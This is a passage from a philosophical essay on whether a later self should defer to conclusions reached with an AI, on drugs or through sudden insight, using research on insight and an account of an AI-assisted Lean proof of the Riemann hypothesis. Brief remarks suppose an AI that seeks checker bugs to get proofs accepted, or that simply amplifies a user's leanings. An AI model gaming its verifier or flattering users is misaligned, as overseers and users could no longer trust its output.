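### Treating a past self as an expert

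Conservatism gives extra weight to a person's own beliefs, but Hedden doesn't. He applies the time-slice view to beliefs, so on his account Ines should treat evidence about her own past opinions exactly as she treats evidence about other people's. He imagines a teleporter that destroys a woman in New York and builds one copy of her in Los Angeles and another in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original woman, but they can work out what each copy should believe about physics without settling that, because it depends on the evidence that copy has.

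Hedden also uses forgetting to criticise conditionalisation, the standard rule for changing one's degrees of confidence. Under this rule, people revise their beliefs when they learn something but have no reason to revise them when they forget. Suppose you are certain that you had cereal this morning. In ten years you won't remember, but you will probably have learned nothing more about today's breakfast, so by this rule you should still be certain. Hedden calls this crazy and would replace the rule with one requiring people to believe whatever their present evidence supports. For Ines, that evidence includes her memory of having reached a conclusion with the AI's help.

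How much that memory should count depends on Hedden's rule about experts. For Hedden, an expert is someone who has all your evidence and more, and who evaluates it rationally. If you learn that an expert gives a claim a probability of 0.9, you should too. The expert can be a weather forecaster, your future self or your past self. Ines should therefore defer to her amplified self if it was an expert, but not just because it was her past self.

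Her amplified self had the studies fresh in mind, but it didn't know that she would fail to explain the argument to her brother, so she now has some evidence it lacked. She can allow for that as Elga recommends for gurus, by asking what her amplified self would have believed if it had known. If the argument was long and technical, her amplified self would have believed almost the same thing.

Ines will find it harder to tell whether her amplified self evaluated the evidence rationally. Suppose she is 80% sure that it did, and her amplified self was 90% confident of the effect on earnings. If it did not, she would go back to being 50% confident. Her overall confidence should then be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82%.

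Hedden's definition doesn't quite fit a person whose main gain from the AI was better reasoning. Hedden describes ideally rational people, who always draw the right conclusion from their evidence, so one can know better than another only by having more evidence. The AI may have helped Ines understand studies she could have read alone. She still has much the same reason to defer to her amplified self as to a forecaster, whom Hedden describes as both better informed and more skilled.

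Podgorski (2016) argues in *A Reply to the Synchronist* that Hedden's view leaves out the process of reasoning, which takes time and can go well or badly, even if a person's present state may settle what she should believe at this moment. Podgorski compares reasoning to Zeno's arrow, which occupies a single place at every instant and still moves. So we can ask how Ines came to change her mind as well as whether her present opinion fits her evidence. If she lost confidence only because her brother laughed at her, she reasoned badly, even if she happened to end up at 82%.

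### When belief should outlast the evidence

Hedden thinks that a person whose evidence gets worse should become less confident. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that she should sometimes stay as confident as before. In his main example, you spend a week building an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat. When you start work on Monday, you are rightly confident that you have an ordinary body. On Friday you switch the duplicate on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. On common assumptions about evidence, yours now fits being the duplicate as well as it fits being the original, so you should be only 50% sure that you are the original. Schwarz thinks you should stay confident, because you have learned nothing since Monday that you would have regarded on Monday as a reason for doubt.

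He points out that following the evidence here would cost you money. On Monday you pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if you went to school. By Saturday you are no longer sure you had a childhood, so you sell the ticket back for 60 cents. You could also use the same method to deceive yourself. Someone frightened by a lump in her neck could have a hundred copies of herself made, all with harmless lumps, and then conclude that she was probably one of the copies and had nothing to fear.

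Schwarz does not rest his argument on ordinary forgetting. If a biologist tells you that frogs have three livers and you later forget the conversation, you may still have evidence for the claim. You generally form such beliefs for good reasons, so having this one suggests that you once had a good reason for it. Ines can say the same about her belief if she generally reasons well with the AI. Hedden and Schwarz would then give her much the same advice, though they disagree about brains in vats.

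Schwarz's principle also suggests a test. Ines can ask whether she would have become less confident if someone had told her on the third evening that she would be unable to explain the argument a week later. As before, the answer depends on whether the argument was long and technical or had seemed simple. Schwarz allows a possible exception for people who have reason to doubt their rationality, so the test is less useful if Ines suspects she was carried away.

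Another of Schwarz's examples shows what Ines should do if the AI was faulty. A treasure is equally likely to be in a red, a green or a blue chest. You look into the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure, the experimenter alters your mind overnight so that it is as it would have been if the chest had been empty. On Wednesday you seem to remember two empty chests. Schwarz thinks you should still give each chest a one-in-three chance, because you would have the same memories wherever the treasure was. Similarly, if the AI merely strengthened whatever opinion Ines was leaning towards, she would now believe in the effect on earnings whether or not it was real. She should go back to the opinion she held before the weekend and look for studies she can follow by herself.

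## Drug-induced insights that the sober person cannot recover

Ines can at least read in her transcript what she concluded. The psychologist and philosopher William James had less useful notes from 1882, when he inhaled a large amount of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, and wrote down his thoughts. He was struggling with the philosophy of Hegel, who taught that opposites are ultimately united. The Paris Review reprints some of his notes, including "What's mistake but a kind of take?" The phrases seemed intensely rational to James while the gas lasted, but when he read them sober, he thought they looked like "meaningless drivel".

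James returned to the subject in *The Varieties of Religious Experience*, the lectures he gave in Edinburgh in 1901 and 1902. He says that the truth slips away as the inhaler comes round and that any remaining words prove to be nonsense, though the sense that they meant something profound persists. He kept one idea, that ordinary waking consciousness is only one kind among several and that no complete account of the world can ignore the others. Unlike the wordplay, this conclusion was one he could state and defend when sober.

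### James's rule about authority

James counts such episodes among mystical states. People can't describe these states adequately, but experience them as knowledge and not just emotion, and the states carry "a curious sense of authority for after-time". He argues that well-developed mystical states have a right to be authoritative for the people who have them, but that nobody else has a duty to accept what they seem to reveal. Their existence, he adds, shows that ordinary reasoning from the senses isn't the only possible source of truth.

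Under this rule, Ines's brother doesn't have to accept her revelations. It is less clear whether she has to accept them herself a week later, because she had the experience but can no longer access it. James's argument for the first part of the rule suggests an answer. He thinks mystics perceive something as directly as other people see a table, so we can't expect arguments to change their minds. Someone who has lost the perception no longer has that reason to dismiss arguments. When James reread his notes, he judged them as any outsider would. The sober person can still treat her earlier certainty as a report from somebody she has reason to trust, but it shouldn't override her doubts.

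She could also take the drug again. James says that people recognise the content of a mystical state when the state returns. But a second dose might bring back only the feeling of certainty. James also warns that an idea's origin in such a state is "no infallible credential", because delusions can arrive in the same way. When someone asked the mathematician John Nash, who had schizophrenia, why he believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world, he replied that these ideas "came to me the same way that my mathematical ideas did".

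### Does the feeling of insight track truth?

On small puzzles, a feeling of insight is some evidence that an answer is right. In one common test, people see three words, such as *cottage*, *Swiss* and *cake*, and look for a fourth that goes with all of them (*cheese*). *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Multiply-Constrained Problem Solving* reports results from more than 400 people who said after each answer whether it had come by insight or by analysis. On these puzzles, 63% of the insight answers were right, compared with 38% of the analytic ones. Two other kinds of word puzzle gave similar gaps, 38% against 19% and 63% against 34%.

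Part of the gap may come from bad guesses. *Normative Data for 84 UK English Rebus Puzzles* repeats a suggestion that insights arrive complete or not at all, whereas people solving a problem analytically may submit a half-finished guess when time is short. A solver who thinks of *cheese* can also test it against all three words in a couple of seconds, but Ines had no such quick test for an argument that took three days.

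People can also attach the feeling to an unrelated claim. Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, which also includes Nash's story. They recruited two samples of 1,500 Americans. Some participants saw statements with the last word missing, such as "Free will is a powerful ____", and had 15 seconds to solve an anagram of the missing word ("oinliusl"). They then saw the full statement, rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), and said whether they had had an aha moment while solving the anagram. Nobody can prove or disprove statements like these, and solving the anagram has no bearing on whether free will is an illusion.

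People rated statements higher when they had had an aha moment, with averages of 7.21 versus 6.35 in the first sample and 7.34 versus 6.52 in the second. The gap was about as large among anagrams that people had solved correctly, so success alone doesn't explain it.

In a further experiment, some participants waited ten seconds between the anagram and the statement. Their average rating was 5.98, compared with 6.94 for people who didn't wait and 5.90 for people who rated every statement before seeing any anagrams. After the delay, aha moments no longer went with higher ratings. Participants reported their aha moments last, but if some had claimed one simply because the statement had struck them as true, the link should have persisted after the delay.

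This experiment did not test whether a short wait would clear Ines's head, because the wait came before people saw the statement. Nobody rated a statement just after an aha moment and again once the feeling had passed.

*The Aha! Glow* (McGuinness, Schooler and colleagues, 2026) has data closer to that. It reanalyses a study in which 53 professional writers and 45 physicists recorded their most creative idea each evening for two weeks, said whether it had felt like an aha moment, and rated its creativity from 1 to 7. Six months later, the participants rated the same ideas again.

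| Whose ideas | Average rating that evening | Average rating six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, with an aha moment | 5.07 | 4.59 |
| Writers, without one | 3.95 | 4.33 |
| Physicists, with an aha moment | 3.98 | 4.45 |
| Physicists, without one | 3.16 | 3.80 |

Only the writers' aha ideas lost value. McGuinness and colleagues think this is because physicists mostly work on problems with a right answer and writers mostly don't. But the two groups differ in many other ways, and both judged their own work.

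A second study avoided both problems. A hundred people solved word puzzles of the *cheese* type and thought up unusual uses for a brick, a tin can and a cardboard box. After each answer, they rated how strong the insight had felt. On the puzzles, the strength of the feeling had an average correlation of 0.59 with getting the answer right. For the unusual uses, its average correlation with two independent judges' ratings was 0.16. Each extra point of insight on a ten-point scale was associated with a rise of 0.27 in people's own rating of an idea, but only 0.08 in the judges' rating.

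Ines's belief about the children's earnings can be right or wrong, so her memory of sudden clarity might count slightly in its favour. Her new ranking of values is more like an idea for how to use a brick, where the strength of that feeling mainly predicts how much people like their own idea.

Researchers can also induce false insights in people. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, Grimmer, Laukkonen and colleagues (2021) gave people anagrams that looked like a word they had been led to expect but actually spelled something else. Many people had an aha moment and gave the expected word. The effect required both the expectation and the visual resemblance. The false insights felt weaker on average than true ones, but this would help Ines only if she remembered how strong her own insight felt and had others to compare it with.

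### Changed beliefs after psychedelics

McGovern, Grimmer and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated theory of false insights and beliefs under psychedelics*, propose that psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin and LSD make insights, including false ones, more frequent and more intense. On this kind of theory, an idea normally feels like an insight because it fits what a person already knows. If a drug loosens that prior knowledge, ideas can arrive with the same feeling without having been checked against it. The proposal draws on laboratory studies of false insights and false memories, and researchers have yet to test much of it on people who have taken the drugs.

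There is better evidence that people's beliefs can change. Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021), in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, followed people before and after they took psychedelics, in an online survey and a clinical trial. On average, participants moved away from physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical, and towards views such as panpsychism, on which mind is present throughout nature. Many of the changes lasted for months, and people who were more impressionable beforehand tended to change more.

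Later results are mixed. The commentary *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* cites a longitudinal study by Nayak and colleagues that found little or no change in such beliefs, although an earlier survey by the same group had found considerable change. Retrospective surveys may attract people who have a conversion to report. This could have inflated a figure cited in *Navigating groundlessness*, that half of the atheists who had an experience on the psychedelic DMT said they were no longer atheists.

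Even if Timmermann and colleagues are right about the size of the change, it is no evidence against physicalism if the drugs would have caused it even if physicalism were true. A defender of the new beliefs could answer that the drug removes a prejudice, or reveals something about consciousness that sober people miss. That is possible, but the defender would need a reason to think so that doesn't depend on how convincing the experience felt. A sober person who can't recall any such reason has little ground for keeping the new belief. The link with impressionability weakens the defender's case further, because it suggests that some people picked up their new views from the people around them or the setting.

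### Do smart drugs improve judgement?

People usually take stimulants to get more work done, not to have revelations. If the drugs improved reasoning, a decision made on them might deserve extra weight afterwards. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested whether they do, using the knapsack problem, in which people choose among items of different weights and values to pack the most value within a weight limit. The task resembles fitting spending into a budget, which is partly what Ines was doing that weekend.

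The obvious method is to pack the items with the most value per kilogram first, but it can fail badly. Suppose the limit is 10 kg, and the choice is between one 6 kg item worth 9 points and two 5 kg items worth 7 points each. The 6 kg item has the most value per kilogram, but once it is in the bag neither of the others fits, so the total is 9. Packing the two 5 kg items instead gives 14. People have to search systematically to find such solutions, since trying things at random wastes most of the effort.

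Forty adults aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart. They took methylphenidate (Ritalin), dextroamphetamine, modafinil and a placebo, one per session, in varying order. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which one they were taking. In each session they tried eight knapsack problems twice. They found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs made no significant difference. The average value of what they packed was slightly lower on the drugs.

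They did try harder. On methylphenidate, they spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they spent on the hardest ones with the placebo. Methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine also led them to move items in or out of the knapsack six or seven more times per attempt. Modafinil's effects on effort were smaller and could be due to chance. But with all three drugs, each move added less value on average, and the first full knapsack people put together had less in common with the best one. Bowman and colleagues infer that people searched less systematically.

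Averaging the results hides a reversal in which people whose moves were more productive than average on the placebo tended to fall below average on the drugs, while weaker performers tended to rise above it. People who reason well unaided may therefore lose the most from taking the drugs. However, participants took single doses at the high end of what doctors prescribe, so the results may not apply to someone who takes a smaller dose every day.

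More recent trials are no more encouraging. *Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance* (2025) compared three groups of students and found no difference in average grades or in how many passed. PsyPost's *Ritalin improves numeric memory but not overall cognition in non-ADHD adults* reports on a trial of a low dose (10 mg) in 25 healthy adults. Participants made fewer errors when holding numbers in mind, but did no better on general working memory or reaction time.

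If Ines had spent her three days on methylphenidate instead of with an AI system, she would remember working unusually long and hard on the question. Such effort normally counts in favour of a decision, but in the knapsack trial the extra effort did not improve participants' solutions.

### Confidence on modafinil

A drug could also raise a person's opinion of their judgement without much changing the judgement itself. The main evidence concerns modafinil, a narcolepsy drug that some air forces allow tired pilots to take. In 1997, Baranski and Pigeau compared it with d-amphetamine and a placebo in sleep-deprived people. Those on modafinil overestimated their performance on mental tests, especially two to four hours after a dose, while those on d-amphetamine or the placebo were good judges of their own performance.

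The effect seems weaker in people who have slept. In *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance* (2004), Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues found that rested volunteers on modafinil could judge fairly accurately which of their individual answers were right. They overrated themselves only slightly on whole tasks, and that could have been chance. *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving* (2008) tested 16 volunteers in a driving simulator after a night awake. Modafinil helped them stay in lane but had less effect on their reaction times and on how often they left the road. It also raised their opinion of their driving, perhaps by more than their driving had improved.

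Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues (2025), in *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*, tested 11 Belgian student pilots who stayed up all night, once on modafinil and once on a placebo. At intervals they predicted how well they would do on a reaction-time test, took it, and then rated how they had done. On the placebo, pilots who rated themselves higher tended to react faster (the correlation with reaction time was −0.35 for predictions and −0.47 for ratings afterwards), but on modafinil the correlation disappeared.

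This apparent loss of self-knowledge may only reflect how little the pilots' reaction times varied on modafinil. On the placebo, their average rose from 326 to as much as 383 milliseconds during the night. On modafinil they really were faster, and their average stayed between 318 and 338. They had much less variation to notice, so their ratings would have tracked it less closely even if they knew themselves just as well.

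The case that modafinil causes overconfidence is therefore fairly good for exhausted people but weak for rested ones. Ines slept normally, so if she had taken modafinil that weekend, she would have had no strong reason to think it had inflated her confidence. She would also have had no reason to think it had improved her views on charity, because pressing a space bar quickly at four in the morning is a very different task from deciding how much one owes to strangers.

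### Agreeing in advance to be bound

In the cases so far, the exceptional self has done the binding. Suppose instead that Ines, who has never taken a psychedelic, is about to go on a psilocybin retreat. Before she leaves, she signs an undertaking to carry out whatever she decides there, even if she can't explain it afterwards. She is sober, has decision-making capacity, and has been told about the medical risks. Her ordinary self has agreed to be overruled, much as P does when he writes his directive.

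The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences can't be evaluated by people who haven't had them. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can find out what it is like only by having it, and personally transformative if it changes what she most cares about. One of Paul's examples is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say they love it and that a human couldn't understand why. P, however, has been manic many times.

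Paul criticizes the textbook method of making decisions, in which one gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies it by its probability and adds up the results. If Ines thought there was a 70% chance that the retreat would be worth 10 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth −5, its expected value would be 7 − 1.5, or 5.5. Paul objects that she can't supply the 10 or the −5, because she doesn't know what the experience would be like for her. If it also changes her values, she will have one set of numbers before it and another after, and the method has no rule for choosing between them.

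Paul allows that she could still rationally choose to go because she wants to discover what the experience is like and who she would become. That is a fair reason to attend a retreat, but not to promise to act on what she concludes there, since she can satisfy her curiosity without making that promise.

Ines's ignorance does not necessarily make her consent invalid, since patients validly consent to a first general anaesthetic or a first amputation without knowing what it will be like. People also agree to accept an arbitrator's ruling before they know what it will be, and nobody expects them to know what it is like to be an arbitrator. But they do know what the dispute is about and what the arbitrator could award, and they can ask how earlier cases went. Ines's undertaking has no such limits, so she might decide to give away a fifth of her income or to leave her job. An arbitrator is also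 supposed to apply standards that both sides accepted beforehand, whereas the self who decides at the retreat may have acquired new ones. Finally, a patient can withdraw consent until the operation starts, but the purpose of the undertaking is to stop Ines from changing her mind.

Lack of acquaintance is the easiest of these defects to repair. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman replied to Paul that people can learn from others that an experience would probably be good for them, even if they can't imagine it. Prospective parents do this when they look at how similar people have fared. Paul answers that a person who chooses this way relies on statistics for a decision she ought to make from her own point of view, and that averages may not apply to her. The first objection is somewhat persuasive when the choice is whether to have a child. It is less persuasive when the choice is whether to trust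 the financial judgements one makes on psilocybin, because other people's experience seems exactly what a careful person would ask about.

The second complaint is harder to answer. Ines would need to hear from people with finances and families like hers who had made similar decisions. A hundred people who gave up smoking after a retreat would tell her very little about large gifts. People still under the influence may approve of their decisions because of the drug, but it wears off, unlike vampirism. The organisers could therefore copy the study of writers and physicists by asking guests to rate their decisions on the last evening and again six months later. They could also ask the guests' spouses.

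Even a good record of this kind would be biased, because the people rating their decisions after six months would be sober. If they had understood something true on the drug and since lost it, they might regret a decision that was right. But for a decision that depends on a change in values, lasting satisfaction is about the best evidence available.

With such a record, Ines could reasonably consent to something narrower, such as agreeing beforehand to donate up to a month's income to a charity she had already looked into, if she still wanted to on the last day of the retreat. She would then know the most she could lose, and people who had made similar gifts could tell her how they later felt about them. Waiting until her second retreat would be wiser still, because she would then know both states, as P does, though James would warn her that she won't remember the first retreat well.

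## The Riemann hypothesis proof: checking a result without redoing the reasoning

Guests who come home from a psilocybin retreat can judge their decisions by little more than how they and their families later feel about them. A mathematician who loses track of an argument may have a certificate, a record that lets someone verify a result without repeating the reasoning that found it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI system, Claude. He released a certificate for the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics it uses.

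The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers. Nobody can predict the next prime from the ones before it, but as Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, mathematicians can predict how common primes should be on average, and the hypothesis implies that the real count stays close to that prediction. For example, the standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, and there are 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error up to a number x doesn't grow much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which is 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … when s is greater than 1 and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only where the real part of s is ½.

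### Outpaced near the finish line

An unreleased version of Claude had already tried to prove the hypothesis that summer. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), it failed but improved a longstanding bound on the fraction of zeros that lie where Riemann conjectured.

In the autumn, Alpöge was working on a simpler problem in which two different ideas could be combined. He steered Claude towards the corresponding situation in the Riemann problem, and Claude gradually took over. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge had hoped to work on the Riemann problem since he was a student, but he says he has little mastery of one of the fields the proof depends on. For the parts where Claude was the expert, he was partly paraphrasing an AI summary that he thought might make no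 sense. Like Ines, he knew what he and the AI had concluded but could not rebuild all of the reasoning alone.

He released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he first joked a paper would have run to more than 250,000 pages, then gave the real figure as 60,000.

### What the checks covered

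Lean, which dates from 2013, is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how it spares mathematicians much of their repeated manual checking. The author of a proof spells out every definition and step, and a small core program, the kernel, tests whether each step follows by the rules, without using the author's reasons for choosing it.

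A proof can pass the kernel and still be worthless, for instance if someone has altered a definition so that the theorem means something trivial. Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: does the formal statement match the informal one, does the code compile, does it prove that statement and not another, and does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

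Lean users, including the volunteers who maintain its shared library, Mathlib, answered all four within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved, assuming standard set theory, never to accept a false proof. The checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the original couldn't interfere with them.

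Loeffler and Stoll published a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), the year before Claude proved it. Claude therefore had no influence over the standard its proof had to meet, whereas Kelly's brain procedure may have changed the standards she used to judge it.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations the theorems rely on. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Six kernels accepted this version too. Williams notes in *An Anthropic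 mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) that for the original proof to be wrong, all the programs that verified it would need unnoticed bugs at the same time.

### How much people understand so far

None of these checks explains the proof. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results from the same day by how well people had digested them, and put this one last.

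Two weeks later, mathematicians had a fairly clear outline of the proof, with a large gap in the middle. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a reading project's map of the proof, divides it into 14 components, most of which support a single hard estimate. Under this estimate, certain weighted sums over the primes never rise far above their expected value throughout long ranges of numbers that start arbitrarily far out. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than ½, the sums would eventually exceed that bound, so there is no such zero. The zeros are symmetrical about ½, so any zero with real part less than ½ would have a partner with real part greater than ½, and is therefore ruled out too.

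Mathematicians can follow this part, but not the estimate itself, which depends on a chain of about √x "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Sums up to a million need about a thousand lifts in a row. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the estimate to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright. The derivation in Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026) is much shorter but also omits the proof of the crucial arithmetic bound. Many mathematicians are interested in the proof; Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne talk about it.

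Rubinstein wrote his guide with the help of three AI systems. This doesn't count against the guide, but a reader who can follow it only by asking another AI questions has not reconstructed the proof unaided.

### Why finding can be harder than checking

The obvious way to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 is to divide by each prime in turn, which fails 22 times before 83 goes in exactly. A quicker solver might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7)(90 + 7). However the answer was found, anyone who hears it can confirm it by multiplying 83 by 97. William James could have thought of the two factors under nitrous oxide and confirmed them the next morning with the same multiplication.

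The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was a certificate of this sort. The conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another. One such rule sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), so (3, 2) becomes (7, 2). Subtracting the square of the second number from the first undoes it. A rule's Jacobian determinant, which is calculated from its derivatives, measures how much the rule stretches space around each point. In this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture is that any polynomial rule whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can be undone by another polynomial rule.

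Mathematicians had been trying to settle the Jacobian conjecture since 1939. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* recounts that Alpöge found a counterexample with the model Claude Fable 5 on 19 July 2026. Other people had verified it by the next morning in London, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Checking a counterexample takes only routine algebra. One confirms that the determinant is constant and that the rule sends two different points to the same place, so it cannot be undone. Terence Tao noted that month, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that it was extremely quick to verify and very unlikely to turn up by brute force.

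Not every claim can be checked so easily. The number 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself, but no single multiplication shows that. The simplest way to be sure is to try dividing it by all 24 primes up to 89, which takes the checker as long as it took the finder. The Riemann hypothesis is also a claim that something doesn't exist, in this case a zero in the wrong place, and there are infinitely many zeros. A finite proof can still cover them all, but it may be far too long for anyone to read.

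### What an amplified self can hand down

An amplified self does best to leave a certificate that the unamplified self can check alone, like the factors of 8,051. The unamplified self can multiply the factors again whenever she doubts the result, so she doesn't need to judge whether the AI, the drug or her own earlier state of mind was reliable.

With the Lean proof, she has to trust some programs, but she doesn't have to trust Claude. Suppose that only one in ten of an AI system's attempted proofs is right, and that the checkers accept all the right proofs and one in a thousand of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 1,000 right proofs and 9 wrong ones pass, so a proof that passes is more than 99% likely to be right, even though the system is wrong 90% of the time. By contrast, when Ines had only her earlier verdict on the children's earnings, her confidence in it depended almost entirely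 on the guess that her amplified self was right 90% of the time.

The calculation assumes that wrong proofs pass the checker only by accident. An AI that had learned to get proofs accepted by any means might look for bugs in the checker, which is a good reason to use several checkers written by different people.

Readers also need to know exactly what the checkers have approved. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. The checkers' approval therefore covers the theorem but not the argument that people were reading. Similarly, if Ines asked the AI for a short, clear explanation of her pledge, it might give her a good one that has little to do with what persuaded her on the third evening.

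A later self has the weakest grounds for accepting a conclusion that comes with no record anyone could check. The later self then faces the problem of forgotten evidence again, and can only ask how reliable the conclusion's source was.

### The dispute over computer proof

Philosophers were arguing about proofs that nobody can read long before Lean existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand configurations, which a computer checked. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians couldn't survey this proof, meaning they couldn't read it through and grasp it as a whole. He argued that they accepted part of it because they trusted the computer, and that this trust rested on experience, as a physicist's trust in an instrument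 does. He concluded that if we count the theorem as proved, we have changed what we mean by proof.

Tymoczko illustrated this with a story about Martian mathematicians, one of whom is a genius called Simon. Simon publishes ordinary proofs at first, then starts to write that a proof is too long to include but that he has verified it himself. His prestige is so great that the others accept his results, and "Simon says" becomes a recognised form of justification. Tymoczko held that appealing to a computer has the same logical form, though we have better grounds for trusting the computer.

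Tyler Burge replied to this line of thought in 1998. In his view, people are entitled to accept what an apparently rational source presents as true unless they have reason to doubt it, and a computer can be such a source. We need our eyes to read the printout, but reading it only gives us access to the theorem and isn't part of our justification for believing it. Someone who hasn't followed the proof could therefore still know the four-colour theorem independently of experience, as mathematicians are usually supposed to know things.

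In practice, Tymoczko and Burge would give Ines similar advice. Tymoczko would ask for the AI's track record. Burge would let her trust the AI by default until she had a specific reason to doubt it, such as a suspicion that it simply agrees with its users.

The Riemann proof has revived the dispute about checking a result without redoing the reasoning. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs are special because a mathematician can in principle check them without taking anyone's word. Traditionally, people could also understand proofs and share them. De Toffoli and Duede concede that mathematicians trust one another outside their own specialities and that ordinary proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes. Readability doesn't guarantee correctness either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of the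 same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres recounts that about eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it and had reported them.

De Toffoli and Duede make a stronger case about understanding. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, reports that many mathematicians feel proofs were always a stand-in for their real aim, human understanding, and proposes giving academic credit for explanations that make a result seem natural. But a person can stand by a theorem without understanding it in this way, because no new situation could make the theorem false, whereas Ines's pledge might no longer hold if her brother fell ill.

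### What Ines could check

Much of the reasoning behind the pledge could come with a certificate. If the AI cited a trial of the worm treatment, Ines can check whether the trial exists and found what the AI said. She can check the household budget too. The AI might have compared hundreds of budgets to find one that allowed for the gift, but if she takes home 4,000 a month, gives 800 and spends 2,900 on everything else, she can quickly see that 300 is left. Checks like these would probably have revealed the misplaced decimal point.

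Predictions take longer to check. On the third evening she could have written down that by the spring she would still be saving 300 a month and her family would not have cancelled a holiday, then checked in the spring whether she was right. A few successes would support her judgement about her own finances, but they would be little evidence about children's earnings twenty years from now.

She can also test whether her views are consistent. Suppose the argument was that people should prevent serious harm when they can do it at modest cost, that the treatment prevents serious harm, and that a fifth of her income is a modest cost. A proof assistant could confirm that the conclusion follows. It could also confirm that if she shouldn't make the gift, at least one of the three premises is false. She can therefore consistently give up her old ranking of family before strangers, or keep it and decide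 that a fifth of her income is not a modest cost.

A more serious limit is that a new true premise can undermine a practical argument, though it can't undermine a valid proof. Suppose the AI described five studies that found an effect on earnings and left out seven that didn't. Ines could confirm every citation and her conclusion could still be wrong. To rule that out, she would have to know that nothing important was missing. That is more like showing that 8,053 is prime than like multiplying 83 by 97, except that she would know when she had tried every possible factor, but not when she had found every relevant study.

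The amplified Ines could have made this easier by reducing the pledge to a numbered list of assumptions, as Rubinstein did with the Riemann proof. Suppose each unit of money she gives raises the children's total earnings by 3 units, and a unit is worth ten times as much to them as to her own family. Then her gift does 30 times as much good there as at home. If the only question is how to weigh one person's good against another's, she should give as long as a stranger's welfare counts for more than a thirtieth of a relative's. The unamplified Ines can follow this arithmetic and consider for herself whether it does.

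She may well accept the thirtieth and still reject the conclusion. The same calculation would favour giving far more than a fifth, until her family was poor enough for the ratio to change, and she never agreed to that. Perhaps her obligation to her family isn't a weight at all, just as a promise to collect a child from school isn't something to set against the good she could do elsewhere in that hour. There is no agreed formal statement of "Ines should give a fifth" for a program to compare with her conclusion. She would have to decide what a checker should check before it could help her with that part, and whether to take anyone else's word on that is a question about moral advice, not about proof.

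## Otto's notebook and the saved AI conversation

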